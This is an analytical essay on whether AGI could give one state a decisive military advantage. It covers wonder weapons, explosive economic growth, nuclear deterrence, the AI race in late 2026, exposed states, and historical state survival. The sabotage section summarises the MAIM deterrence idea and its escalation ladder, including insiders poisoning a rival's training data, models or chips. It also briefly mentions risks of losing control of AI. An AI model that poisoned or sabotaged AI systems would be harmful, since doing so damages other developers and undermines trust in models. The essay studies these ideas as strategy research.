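A single invention might make a general lead unnecessary. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, his testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, Mitre (2025) warned that AGI might suddenly produce a "wonder weapon" that gives whoever has it first a decisive advantage, a danger he had identified with his RAND colleague Joel Predd. His example is an AI so good at finding flaws in an enemy's networks that it could carry out a "splendid first cyber strike", leaving the enemy unable to retaliate with a cyberattack of its own. Even after such a strike, the enemy could still retaliate with its submarines.

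Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* lists other candidates for a wonder weapon, such as an AI that makes the whole battlefield visible or outthinks human commanders. It adds that, almost by definition, nobody can predict exactly what such a weapon would look like.

In his chapter of Kreps and colleagues, Fearon objects to the assumption that AGI may have any power that physics allows. He argues that there would then be infinitely many threats and no way to prepare for them, so the only rational policy would be to destroy AI research everywhere. He considers wonder weapons too unlikely to justify an intense arms race. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller 2026) similarly advises the United States to prepare to withstand military surprises from AI instead of betting on an overwhelming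 advantage for whoever develops AGI first.

However, weapons that are hard to predict do sometimes appear. Chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom in December 1938, and the United States destroyed Hiroshima with an atomic bomb less than seven years later. The bomb needed enormous factories, whereas a cyber weapon would need only computers that the leading state already owned, so rivals would get less warning. But cyberattacks tend to have temporary effects, so one would probably not be decisive on its own.

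### Outgrowing everyone else

Tom Davidson describes a route that requires no weapons in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). Today, economic growth does little to increase the number of workers. If AI and robots did the work, a country could use its output to build more workers, who would produce more output. Larger economies might then grow faster than smaller ones. Davidson represents this with the equation

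**Y(t) = Y₀ ÷ (1 − kY₀t)**

where *Y₀* is the size of the economy at the start, *t* is the number of years and *k* sets the strength of the feedback. The growth rate at any moment is *k* times the size of the economy. The table uses *k* = 0.001, chosen for illustration, and two economies that begin at 25 and 20.

| Year | Larger economy | Its growth rate | Smaller economy | Its growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
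| 0 | 25 | 2.5% | 20 | 2% |
| 30 | 100 | 10% | 50 | 5% |
| 38 | 500 | 50% | 83 | 8.3% |

The larger economy starts 25 per cent ahead and is six times as big as the smaller one after 38 years, even though neither country has acted against the other. The equation makes it infinitely large in year 40, so the model must fail before then, as land, energy or some other input runs short. The argument still holds if growth speeds up for long enough to open a wide gap.

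One objection Davidson considers is that countries trade, so a group of trading partners grows like a single economy. The United States produces about 25 per cent of world output. If the other 75 per cent traded without it, the same equation would take their output from 75 to 750 in 12 years, while the United States went from 25 to 36. Its share would fall below 5 per cent. A country therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest of the world combined.

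Davidson thinks AI could raise the United States' share of world output to about 70 per cent, because Britain's share grew eightfold during the industrial revolution. The comparison is loose, since on the economist Angus Maddison's estimates that rise took from about 1500 to 1870. A group of countries would start closer to 70 per cent, because the United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output.

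No country makes everything it needs. If the United States stopped trading, it would have to work out how to make ASML's chipmaking machines and much else. Davidson supposes that a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output to a third of its previous level. At the historical pace of one doubling every 30 years, recovery would take almost 50 years, but an economy that doubled every year would recover in about 19 months. A government that expected such growth might accept the loss, or threaten to stop trading to get better terms.

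Davidson thinks the most convincing objection is that other countries could copy the leader's technology. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for decades by adopting technology invented elsewhere. American AI companies would also compete to sell their services abroad, where most of the world's factories are. An American AI might teach German workers to build advanced robots in a German factory, which would leave the robots in Germany. To prevent this, the US government would have to block sales that made American companies rich. Davidson thinks that would take a large, coordinated effort, most plausibly by a small group that had seized power or by an alliance trying to outgrow authoritarian states.

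But copying may not speed up as much as invention does. Suppose the leader's AI invents at 100 times the normal speed, while human engineers abroad need a year to take apart and copy a new product. By then, the leader is 100 years of ordinary progress ahead. If the followers have AI that speeds up copying ten times, they need about five weeks, during which the leader advances by ten years. If their AI speeds up copying 100 times, they fall only one year behind. Copying therefore protects the followers much better if they have AI nearly as good as the leader's.

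A lead in growth might also become permanent. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that claimed most of the solar system's resources while it was ahead could keep its advantage even after others caught up in technology. Davidson calls the whole analysis speculative and does not address whether other countries would use force to stop the leader.

### From better AI to a stronger army

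An AI lead does not become a military lead on its own. Fearon points out that if an AI proposes a brilliant way to use drone swarms, someone still has to build factories and settle thousands of production details. The armed forces then have to test the drones, train with them and reorganise around them, and different branches will disagree about how. Mitre says that military history suggests adopting a technology well matters more than inventing it. Britain first used tanks in battle in 1916, but Germany defeated France in 1940 with fewer tanks than its enemies had, because it grouped them together, gave them radios and trained their crews to work with aircraft.

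Suppose a new weapon takes three years to go from an AI's design to trained units, and the rival's AI is three months behind. The rival will have an AI as good as the one that designed the weapon for two years and nine months before the leader's first units are ready. Software updates are much quicker, and better guidance could reach a million existing drones within days, so a short lead is most useful to a country that already has machines it can update.

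Aschenbrenner answers that robots would build the factories too. The value of a lead then depends on how quickly industry can double. The table assumes that both countries start with equal industries and that the follower begins the same growth three months or a year later.

| Time for industry to double | Leader's advantage after a three-month lead | Leader's advantage after a one-year lead |
|---|---|---|
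| One year | 1.2 times | 2 times |
| Three months | 2 times | 16 times |
| One month | 8 times | About 4,100 times |

Davidson estimates that machines and factories might take about a year to double soon after AGI, though he thinks it could be faster if AI software improved very rapidly first. At that pace, a three-month lead would give the leader only about 20 per cent more industry. China manufactures nearly twice as much as the United States, so the United States would need a lead of almost a year just to draw level. If doubling took a month, a three-month lead could give the United States about four times as much industry as China. Much of the disagreement about short leads depends on the doubling time, for which nobody has good evidence.

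### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from July 1945, when it tested its first, until August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested one. In those four years the United States conquered no other country. It did not force the Soviet army out of eastern Europe, and its monopoly did not stop a communist takeover in Czechoslovakia or the blockade of West Berlin in 1948.

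Part of the reason is that the monopoly was weaker than it looked. The United States had two bombs at the end of 1945, nine in 1946 and 13 in 1947, and only about 30 aircraft that could drop them. In May 1949, when it had many more bombs, a Pentagon committee under General Hubert Harmon studied a plan to drop 133 of them on 70 Soviet cities. The committee estimated that the attack might kill 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent, but would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender. Meanwhile, the Soviet army could have overrun much of western Europe.

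The United States also could not have occupied the Soviet Union. At 20 troops and police per thousand inhabitants, occupying a population of about 175 million would have required 3.5 million personnel, but the entire American armed forces had shrunk to about 1.5 million by 1947. So the atomic bomb did not give the United States a decisive strategic advantage.

American leaders also had little wish to try. The philosopher Bertrand Russell was among those who suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war while the nuclear monopoly lasted, but Harry Truman's government never did. The public wanted its soldiers home, and the United States was already the richest country in the world.

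The episode shows that a state can have a great advantage and not use it for conquest, but it is weak evidence of what a different state would do. Few people would expect Hitler to have shown the same restraint if he had held the only atomic bombs. European empires often used their technological leads to take territory. At Omdurman in 1898, a British-led army with machine guns and modern artillery killed more than 10,000 Sudanese and lost about 50 men, and Britain then ruled Sudan for more than half a century. A country with robot soldiers might also be able to occupy its enemies, which Truman's United States could not do.

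The American nuclear monopoly is evidence of how hard it is to judge how long a lead will last. The first Soviet bomb was close to a copy of the American design, which Soviet spies had obtained. Three weeks after the Soviet test, before American officials had confirmed it, a CIA report still gave mid-1953 as the most likely date for the first Soviet bomb. A government that overestimates how long it will stay ahead may see no need to hurry, while one that expects its lead to end soon has more reason to attack while it can.

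### Where the race stands in late 2026

No country leads in AI models by anything close to 25 years. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reported scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis on 23 October. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 points, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 55. Recent models from OpenAI and Google scored 53.

Kimi is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. American companies have since released better models, but *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) still put Kimi only 93 days behind the best proprietary ones on 3 December. *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* (Tom's Hardware) reports a similar estimate from Mozilla.

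Test scores could understate the American lead. Companies may keep their strongest models for their own use, and a model trained on a rival's answers can score well even if its makers couldn't produce the next advance. China also has less computing power. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after it introduced an earlier model, Kimi K3, in July, because demand had exceeded its capacity. If AI does the research, the number of copies a country can run matters as much as their quality.

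A lead of 93 days would be worth 25 years of normal progress only if progress ran about 100 times faster than normal, which would require AI to do most of the research itself. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, tested whether AI can do this. Recent models were asked to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had just published and the models had never seen. The models ran experiments costing thousands of dollars, and the best result achieved 15 per cent of the human technique's improvement. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), also from Epoch AI, tested six models and found that none met the standard expected of the group's employees.

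These tests measure whether AI can replace researchers, but AI can speed up their work long before then. It already does much of the programming behind AI research. The evaluation group METR sees fast progress, and its paper *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also warns that the relevant abilities are getting harder to measure. Even if AI learns to do whole projects, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* notes that a shortage of computing power or the need for real-world experiments could slow it down.

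On this evidence, no state is close to a decisive strategic advantage over China or the United States. The gap between the two is small now, but the same 93 days could give the leader a much larger advantage if research suddenly sped up. The leading country would also need its companies to act together. Several American companies are nearly level at the front, and as long as they compete to sell their best models, they will help other countries keep up.

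Most other countries are much further behind than China. A government without its own AI industry can download Kimi within hours of its release, but may have few data centres to run the model and no factories able to build the weapons it designs.

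## Which states would be exposed first, and how could they respond?

A country with no AI industry may still be safe if it has nuclear weapons, or an ally that would use them on its behalf. Most countries have neither. The table sorts the 193 UN members by their main protection against conquest.

| Main protection | States | Share of the world's people | What could undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their own nuclear weapons | 9 | About 46% | AI that finds the weapons or blocks retaliation |
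| A nuclear ally's promise | 33 | About 9% | A quick seizure that the ally decides not to fight over |
| Only the norm against conquest and the cost of war and occupation | 151 | About 45% | Cheap autonomous weapons, automated policing, or a conqueror that can ignore sanctions |

The 33 states are the NATO members without their own nuclear weapons, plus Japan, South Korea, Australia and, on Russia's side, Belarus. Some cases are unclear. Saudi Arabia signed a mutual defence pact with Pakistan in September 2025, but officials have given conflicting answers about whether it covers nuclear weapons. Taiwan is not a UN member and has no formal guarantee, although the United States might well fight for it.

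The 151 states with neither kind of nuclear protection would be at risk first, because an attacker would not need AGI or a way past nuclear deterrence. Most of them have no neighbour that wants their land, but the danger is greatest where a stronger country already has a claim or a foothold. Russia has a foothold in the breakaway regions of Moldova and Georgia, and Venezuela claims about two-thirds of Guyana.

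An attacker could also test whether a nuclear ally would keep its promise, without attacking that ally's weapons. If it quickly seized a border town in a country the United States had promised to defend, Washington would have to decide whether the town was worth the risk of nuclear war. The United States keeps about 28,500 troops in South Korea partly so that an invasion would kill Americans and make it hard for the United States to stay out of the war. If robots replaced these troops, the promise would be harder to believe, because few voters would demand a war over destroyed robots.

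Some of the nine nuclear powers are also safer than others. North Korea has perhaps 50 warheads and relies heavily on land-based launchers, so it would be in danger long before Russia, which has more than 4,000 warheads and a large submarine fleet.

### Getting nuclear weapons

People who warn against giving up nuclear weapons usually cite Ukraine. When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Ukraine inherited about 1,900 strategic warheads, more than Britain, France and China had combined. In the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994, the United States, Britain and Russia promised to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force against it. Ukraine sent its last warheads to Russia in 1996. The memorandum did not oblige anyone to defend Ukraine. If Ukraine was attacked or threatened with nuclear weapons, the signatories had to take the matter to the UN Security Council, where Russia has a veto.

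Ukraine would have had difficulty keeping the nuclear weapons it inherited from the Soviet Union. Russia controlled the launch codes, Ukraine lacked much of the industry needed to maintain warheads, and the United States and Russia would have isolated it while its economy was collapsing. Ukraine might have solved the technical problems within a few years, but Russia would have had a strong reason to attack before then. Governments elsewhere have mostly drawn the simpler lesson that a state with nuclear weapons does not get invaded.

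Several American allies have debated nuclear weapons more openly since 2025. Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, told parliament in March 2025 that the country should look at its nuclear options. France offered to discuss protecting its European allies with its own arsenal, and a year later President Emmanuel Macron announced it would add to its roughly 290 warheads. In a 2025 poll by the Asan Institute in Seoul, 76 per cent of South Koreans wanted their country to have its own bomb. In December 2025 a security official in the Japanese prime minister's office told reporters that Japan should have nuclear weapons, although the government restated its policy against them. Japan has about 8.6 tonnes of separated plutonium in the country, enough for roughly 1,000 bombs if each takes 8 kilograms, as international inspectors assume.

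Such a country is in the most danger after it starts building a bomb and before it has one. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, when Iran had highly enriched uranium but no weapon.

Even a very small arsenal could then be worth a lot. If a country has ten warheads and an attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one, there is still about a 10 per cent chance that at least one survives. In the earlier worked example, the attacker's net gain from conquering a country without nuclear weapons was only 7. A 10 per cent chance of losing 73, which is less than the value of the prize, would cancel that gain. But each new arsenal adds chances of theft, accident and miscalculation, and a small one gives its owner more reason to fire early in a crisis.

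### Larger arsenals and launch on warning

States that already have nuclear weapons can build more, so that more would survive an attack. China has roughly doubled its arsenal since 2020, to at least 600 warheads. New START, the last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026.

A state may not be able to develop new warheads quickly enough to respond to a sudden advance in AI. Generous and colleagues note that even modest changes to American warheads typically take a decade, and they doubt that any change would reliably protect existing systems against weaknesses found by AI. They think it is safer to prepare many different ways of striking back.

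A faster response is launch on warning, the policy of firing missiles before the enemy's warheads can destroy them in their silos. Pimpale lists higher alert levels among the defender's options, along with treaties and alliances. The United States and Russia can launch on warning, and the Pentagon believes China is working towards it.

Launching on warning creates a risk of launching by mistake. On 9 November 1979, a training program made American screens show a massive Soviet attack. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly, found no missiles and stood down within minutes. If a country has one such alarm every five years and one alarm in 500 leads to a launch, the chance of an accidental nuclear war over 50 years is about 2 per cent. If faster enemy missiles leave less time for checking and one alarm in 50 leads to a launch, the chance rises to about 18 per cent. A state with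 enough submarines safely at sea does not have to run this risk.

### Drones, coalitions and borrowed AI

States without nuclear weapons can make themselves harder to invade. A million small attack drones at $500 each would cost $500 million, about a fifth of what Estonia spends on defence each year. The country would also need trained crews, spare batteries, mines and stores of food. All of this would have to be in place before the war, because a small country can fall quickly, as Kuwait did when Iraq overran it in two days in 1990. Small drones and mines are hard to use for conquering a large neighbour, so buying them is unlikely to provoke one.

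Drones offer a country much less protection if its enemy can make far more of them. Many drone parts also come from China, which could cut off the supply.

A coalition can make up for a state's small size, but it deters an attacker only if the attacker expects it to form. The coalition that freed Kuwait assembled only after the invasion, and Ukraine's supporters have not sent armies. Foreign troops stationed in a small state in peacetime are therefore more useful to it than a promise to consult in an emergency.

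A country that is behind in AI could also get it from a patron. This would help against any attacker except the patron, which could cut off the service or use it to spy. Russia's loss of Starlink in February 2026 shows how quickly an army can come to depend on something it does not control. An open-weight model running on a country's own computers would avoid part of this problem because its maker could not switch it off.

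*Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything* discusses a bolder plan, in which middle powers build their own leading AI. Leicht, a policy researcher, expects the United States to respond with tariffs, less intelligence sharing and limits on chip exports. The middle powers could in turn threaten to withhold Dutch chipmaking machines and South Korean memory chips until Washington agreed to share. Leicht thinks this probably won't happen, because politicians are moving too slowly and the plan gets harder with every month of delay.

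### Sabotaging the leader's AI

A weaker state might instead try to stop the leader before AI gives it a decisive advantage. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, sets out this idea as Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Each great power would threaten to sabotage any rival's attempt to dominate the others through AI. The paper argues that waiting would be too dangerous, because the rival might succeed and rule everyone, or lose control of its AI and endanger everyone.

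The response could escalate in steps:

1. Spies read the messages of AI developers and find out what they are building.
2. Insiders or hackers quietly damage the training data, the model or the chips, so that the finished AI disappoints.
3. Open cyberattacks disable a data centre's cooling or power supply.
4. Missiles hit the data centre or its power station.
5. The attacker threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI.

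Hendrycks and his co-authors think this kind of deterrence already exists, because AI projects are hard to protect. A data centre above ground has no defence against a hypersonic missile, and an underground one would take three to five times as long to build. They want governments to keep the standoff stable by agreeing on the escalation steps, building data centres far from cities, allowing inspections and promising not to fortify their projects. They model that promise on the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences.

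Sabotage usually only delays a rival. Stuxnet destroyed about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges, and Iran replaced them within about a year. The RAND analyst Michael Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. He also sees no clear point at which an attack would be justified, since AI will probably improve in many small and uneven steps. Each side would watch the other for a breakthrough it might not recognise, and could start a war by misreading the signs.

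Mazarr also thinks the analogy with nuclear deterrence is backwards. Nuclear weapons kept the peace because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM depends on a constant readiness to do so. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a formal model to make a related point: a state in a nuclear standoff can safely wait, but waiting is dangerous in a race to AGI because the loser cannot retaliate. This result assumes that the first state to build AGI would dominate completely. If Fearon is right that well-prepared nuclear forces would survive AGI, the loser could still retaliate and would have much less reason to attack early.

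Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum prefer mutual deterrence to a race because deterrence would slow both sides down. But they warn that better surveillance and cyber defences could make quiet sabotage impossible. That would leave only the threat of missile strikes, which they consider dangerously unstable.

### Would racing invite an attack?

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the usual case for an AI race also implies that racing is dangerous. People who want the United States to race generally assume that superintelligence would bring decisive military power and that governments understand this. If so, China and Russia would see an American project as a threat to their survival and might attack it, hoping to keep the war limited. The United States could avoid this danger only if its rivals did not understand the stakes, did not know about the project, or thought they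 could win the race themselves.

The argument is strong against anyone who accepts both assumptions, but it doesn't show that either is true. Neither China nor Russia is known to have attacked an American AI project to stop it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests that leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and would hesitate to fight a nuclear power over something that looks harmless. Rendall and his coauthors think an attack would become much more likely if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. They also warn that the AI race could help turn a crisis over Taiwan into a war.

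Karl Mueller, also of RAND, argues in his chapter of Kreps and colleagues that what leaders believe about AI matters more than what it can do. A simple calculation, which is not Mueller's, shows how much. Suppose a government thinks there is a chance *b* that a rival's AI project will end its independence, and that sabotage has a chance *s* of preventing this. If the government values its survival at *L* and nuclear war would cost it *D*, the highest risk of nuclear war worth running is

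**s × b × L ÷ D**

With the earlier values of 2,000 for survival and 10,000 for the damage of nuclear war, and a 50 per cent chance that sabotage works, a government that puts *b* at 10 per cent should accept up to a 1 per cent risk of nuclear war. If a frightening intelligence report raises *b* to 50 per cent, the government should accept up to a 5 per cent risk, even if the report is wrong. Mueller therefore advises the leading country not to exaggerate what AGI will do for its army. AI companies have the opposite incentive, because large claims attract investors.

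Mueller also points out that China might not want to stop American projects. It could let the United States pay for the breakthroughs, then steal or copy them and try to put them to better use. In that case, attacking American laboratories would destroy work China hoped to benefit from.

Game theorists disagree about whether the rivals could agree to slow down. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts with a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by sabotaging the other, regardless of what the other does. Both choose sabotage, even though both would grow faster if they cooperated. Katzke and Futerman instead see a trust dilemma, in which each country would rather hold back if it is confident that the other will too, so inspections could solve the problem. Inspections would not be enough in Root's initial game, but Root finds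 that cooperation can become worthwhile when the game includes shared dangers, such as losing control of AI.

However, inspections may not be feasible. Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to be easy to distinguish from ordinary AI. Political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who also wrote a chapter in Kreps and colleagues' volume, argue that military and civilian AI look almost the same, and that inspectors would have to see industrial and military secrets to tell them apart. Current practice supports their view, because the companies and data centres that serve ordinary customers also train the next leading models.

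### Reassuring rivals

The leader could try to convince other governments that it would not use AI to destroy them, and even a promise they only partly believed would help. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States might do this. A rival has to believe three things before it fears for its survival: that AI can bring a decisive advantage, that the United States will get there first, and that it would use the advantage to attack. If the rival thinks each is 50 per cent likely given the ones before it, it faces a 12.5 per cent risk of attack by its own estimate. If reassurance cuts the last probability to 10 per cent, that risk falls to 2.5 per cent. By the formula above, the risk of nuclear war the rival would accept then falls from 1.25 to 0.25 per cent.

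A government's sacrifices to show good intentions are weak evidence, because an aggressive government would make the same ones to avoid being attacked while it builds its AI. A penalty for breaking a promise not to attack works better, but it has to exceed the gain from conquest. One idea is for the United States to keep many of its AI chips in a foreign country and use them remotely, knowing it would lose them if it attacked anyone. If the chips are worth 40 and conquest would bring 100, an aggressive government still gains 60. It might also recapture the chips, or grow so rich that it no longer needs them.

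Other proposals would limit what the United States could do. Developers could train AI models to refuse to help violate another country's sovereignty, but such training is unreliable and rivals could not easily check it. Congress could take more control over the decision to go to war. A bill proposed in 2014 would have required consultation before combat that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, so it might not have covered an hour-long attack by robots. Engineers might one day build weapons that work only after an enemy attacks, but each side would try to fool them.

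Intentions can also change. The United States insisted that Ukraine's borders be respected during Trump's first term and threatened to take Greenland during his second. Even a rival that believed an American promise could not be sure that the next president would keep it.

### Riding out the transition

Under Frelinger and Mueller's Rideout strategy, the United States would prepare for military surprises and make its AI industry hard to cripple, rather than try to win the AI race or slow it down. Mazarr proposes a similar strategy in which Washington and Beijing would also formally promise not to attack each other's AI. Both countries would spread out and harden their data centres, improve their intelligence, and invest enough to stay close to the frontier.

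This is the most attractive option for a great power because it does not require knowing when AGI will arrive or what it will do. But it is expensive from the start, and Guyana or Moldova could not afford it. Mueller notes that protecting most of an AI industry may achieve little if an enemy can attack the rest, and private companies may refuse to pay for backup sites they hope never to need. Protection also makes it harder to reassure rivals. A country that makes its AI impossible to sabotage removes a rival's last means of stopping it, so the rival might attack before the work is finished. That danger would be smaller if both sides built their defences gradually and at the same time.

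For most countries, the practical responses make conquest less likely without making war more likely. A small state that stockpiles drones and invites in friendly troops, or a nuclear power that sends more submarines to sea, gives its rivals little reason to strike first. Launching nuclear missiles on warning of an attack, rushing to build nuclear weapons and attacking a rival's data centres also make conquest harder, but each can start an unplanned war. Frightened governments will be tempted by these measures because they work quickly. China and the United States are close together in AI and can both retaliate, so on present evidence these measures look more dangerous than the possibility that either country could conquer the other.

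## If conquest returned, which states would survive and why?

A return of conquest would reliably favor strong and well-governed states only if it worked as a process of selection. Many states would have to die, lasting traits would have to determine which ones survived, and the survivors would have to keep those traits or pass them on. The historical record only partly supports the idea that conquest works this way.

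### States between rivals

Fazal finds that the states most likely to be eliminated by force since 1816 were buffer states, which lie between two rivals. Each rival might be content to leave the buffer alone, but neither can trust the other to do the same, so each has a reason to take it first. Poland tried both internal reform and alliances in the eighteenth century, but its neighbours still divided it.

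According to Knowt's notes on Fazal's 2004 article, a buffer state's yearly risk of violent death was about 2.4 times that of other states, while power and alliances made no clear difference. The result held when Fazal left out state deaths in the Second World War. *Political Geography and the Survival of States* (2025), a chapter of Lemke's book, finds the same pattern in a wider population that includes unrecognised states. It also finds that buffers lose more wars, which helps to explain why they die. They may lose because they are weak or because their neighbours are great powers.

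Diplomatic standing mattered too. Fazal notes that in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, African and Asian countries that had only trade treaties with European empires died more often than those where the empires kept embassies and consulates. Britain signed treaties with Sindh and Punjab but never set up a diplomatic mission in either, and it annexed both in the 1840s.

Location is a poor basis for selection because a country can't copy another's position on the map, and each conquest moves the rivals' borders, which may turn a safe country into the next buffer. Rivalries also end. Germany invaded Belgium twice on its way to France, but Belgium has been much safer since France and Germany became allies. Nepal and Bhutan lie between India and China. In *Tanisha Fazal* (2014), an E-International Relations interview given soon after Russia took Crimea, Fazal suggested that Ukraine could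 be seen as a buffer between Russia and NATO.

### Did war reward states that could tax?

The sociologist Charles Tilly gave the best-known contrary view in *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime*: "War makes states." As armies grew larger and more expensive, rulers who could tax and recruit people without relying on local lords had an advantage. They took land from rulers who couldn't, and the new land helped pay for the next war. Tilly estimated that Europe had about 200 states in 1500 and as few as 25 in 1918.

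In *War Did Make States*, Cederman, Galano Toro and colleagues (2023) matched maps of Europe's borders with 346 wars between 1490 and 1790. Over those three centuries, the chance that two random points in Europe lay in the same state rose from 9 to 23 per cent. States that had already gained land in war tended to gain more. During the Thirty Years' War, for example, Sweden extracted so much from conquered German territory that it hardly needed to raise taxes at home.

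*The Economic Origins of the Territorial State* (Abramson 2016) used the same border data and found that small states were more likely to survive than large ones. Before mass conscription, a rich city could hire an army, and fifteenth-century Venice had 60 per cent more revenue than France. Cederman and colleagues largely resolve the disagreement by separating wartime from peacetime. Small states died more often than large ones in wartime but less often in peacetime, when royal marriages and inheritance could merge two countries. But Cederman and colleagues find little support for a "Darwinian" process driven by conquest alone, and the number of states in the data fell only from 263 to 215.

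The kind of state that did best in war also varied from place to place. Karaman and Pamuk (2013) find that authoritarian governments did worse in war if their economies were more urban, and representative governments did worse if theirs were more rural. *War, Interaction Capacity, and the Structures of State Systems* argues that competition produces centralised states where states are densely packed, but looser empires where they are not.

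Tilly's account fits early modern Europe fairly well, while Fazal's fits the period since 1816 better. One possible reason is that three centuries of war had already removed many of Europe's weakest states before Fazal's data begin. If the remaining states were more alike, differences in strength would explain less. But Lemke's much wider list, which includes many weak states outside Europe, also shows no link between strength and survival.

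### How long would selection take?

Fazal's counts allow a rough estimate of a state's yearly risk of violent death. Before 1945, one state disappeared every three years on average, when the world had about 65 states, a third of today's number. The yearly risk of death from any cause was therefore 1 ÷ (3 × 65), or about 0.5 per cent. If 70 per cent of those deaths were violent, as in the full list since 1816, the risk of violent death was about 0.36 per cent a year, or one in 280. A state that faced this risk for 80 years would have a 25 per cent chance of dying violently, which fits Fazal's finding that about a quarter of states did.

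The true rate may have been higher. In *Introducing the International System(s) Dataset (ISD), 1816--2011*, Griffiths and Butcher (2013) point out that the standard list Fazal used leaves out many nineteenth-century states, partly because it required diplomatic relations with Britain and France. The second version of their list, in *States and their international relations since 1816* (Butcher and Griffiths 2020), has 482 states, compared with Fazal's 202.

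At a rate of 0.36 per cent a year, violent state death would eliminate about seven of today's 193 UN members each decade. That would be a catastrophe, but it would change the mix of states slowly. The table shows how long states with a protective trait, such as a large stock of drones, would take to make up three-quarters of the survivors if they started as half of all states.

| Average yearly risk at the start | If unprotected states are twice as likely to die | If only unprotected states die |
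|---|---|---|
| 0.36% (the rate before 1945) | About 460 years | About 150 years |
| 3.6% (ten times higher) | About 46 years | About 15 years |

If unprotected states were only twice as likely to be eliminated as protected ones, nearly four-fifths of all states would be gone before protected states made up three-quarters of the survivors. That shift would be even slower if eliminated states were later restored with their old traits.

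Few traits of a government last for 150 years. Between 1918 and 1949, Germany went from a monarchy to a republic, then to a Nazi dictatorship, and then to two rival states. At the old rate of conquest, most governments would change for other reasons long before conquest had much effect on which kinds of government survived.

### Many small conquests

Small land grabs at the pace of the past century would hardly affect which states survive. Altman's data include 175 attempts since 1918, or about five every three years. If attempts were spread evenly across 193 states, each state would be a target about once every 116 years. If each successful attempt took 1 per cent of a country's remaining land, it would take about 70 to halve the country. But most attempts target a few states, which could be in serious danger even if most others were not.

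AI would have to make conquests larger and much more frequent for selection among states to work within decades. Each conquest might then provide the resources for the next, as in early modern Europe. But Europe never became a single empire, because threatened states rearmed, formed alliances or sheltered behind difficult terrain. Nationalism later reversed the trend toward larger states. The chance that two random points in Europe lay in the same state peaked at about 37 per cent during the Second World War and fell to 17 per cent after the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia broke up. Europe had last been so divided in the early seventeenth century.

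Losing a war is also less likely to remove a weak government if the state survives. Schenoni argues in *Bringing War Back In* that today's wars have contradictory effects on state building because losers survive as well as winners.

### A single victor

If one state gained a lead that no other could resist, a single contest could settle which kind of government ruled the world. Chance would play a larger role than it does in selection over many generations. The victor might win because it had more computers or because its spies stole the right model at the right time. Its laws, official language and treatment of prisoners would then spread even if none of them had helped it win.

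A single victory can have lasting effects, as it did in China. The state of Qin conquered its last rival in 221 BC. Its dynasty collapsed about 15 years later, but the Han dynasty that followed kept much of the Qin's centralised administration and ruled for most of the next four centuries.

A victor that controlled the whole world would also have no foreign rival to exploit its mistakes, so it could govern badly for a long time without losing a war. In *Why a World State Is Inevitable*, the political scientist Alexander Wendt (2003) describes a more hopeful route to a single government. He expects increasingly destructive wars and people's struggle for recognition to lead to a world state in stages. By that reasoning, an empire that denied its subjects recognition would remain unstable. But Wendt assumes that those subjects could keep struggling, and automated policing might make that very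 hard.

### Submission without death

Weaker states might also keep their flags and UN seats while following a stronger state's orders, and many of them would not count as dead by Fazal's definition. Historical records probably miss some of this coercion too. Cederman and colleagues note that many apparently peaceful transfers of land in early modern Europe happened because weak states gave in to threats.

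States that hoped to stay independent would have a strong reason to copy the leading states. Japan did this after American warships forced it to open its ports in the 1850s. Within about 40 years it had a conscript army, a national tax system and a constitution on European lines, and had defeated China in a war. Copying can also work without much fighting. Huang and Kang, cited by Cederman and colleagues, found that emulation and learning rather than war created the state system in East Asia in the first millennium AD.

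Traits can spread much faster through copying than through conquest. If 5% of the remaining unreformed states copied the leaders each year, half would have done so in about 14 years. If unreformed states were instead eliminated by force at the pre-1945 rate, it would take about 190 years to eliminate half of them.

Fear seems to make states copy one another's technology faster. *Technological Change and the International System* examines two centuries of data and finds that countries adopted new technology faster when power was less concentrated, which it attributes to stronger competition between states. If that holds for AI, governments would copy one another fastest when several great powers were close in strength, as China and the United States are now, and might copy more slowly once one state was far ahead.

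### Would the winning traits be good for citizens?

The traits that help a state survive may not be the ones its people want. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that governments serve their citizens largely because they need them to pay taxes, run offices and fight in wars, and because police officers and soldiers can refuse orders. Following Tilly, it argues that the need for skilled workers and willing soldiers encouraged states to build schools and extend political rights. Governments funded mainly by oil need their citizens less and tend to give them less say.

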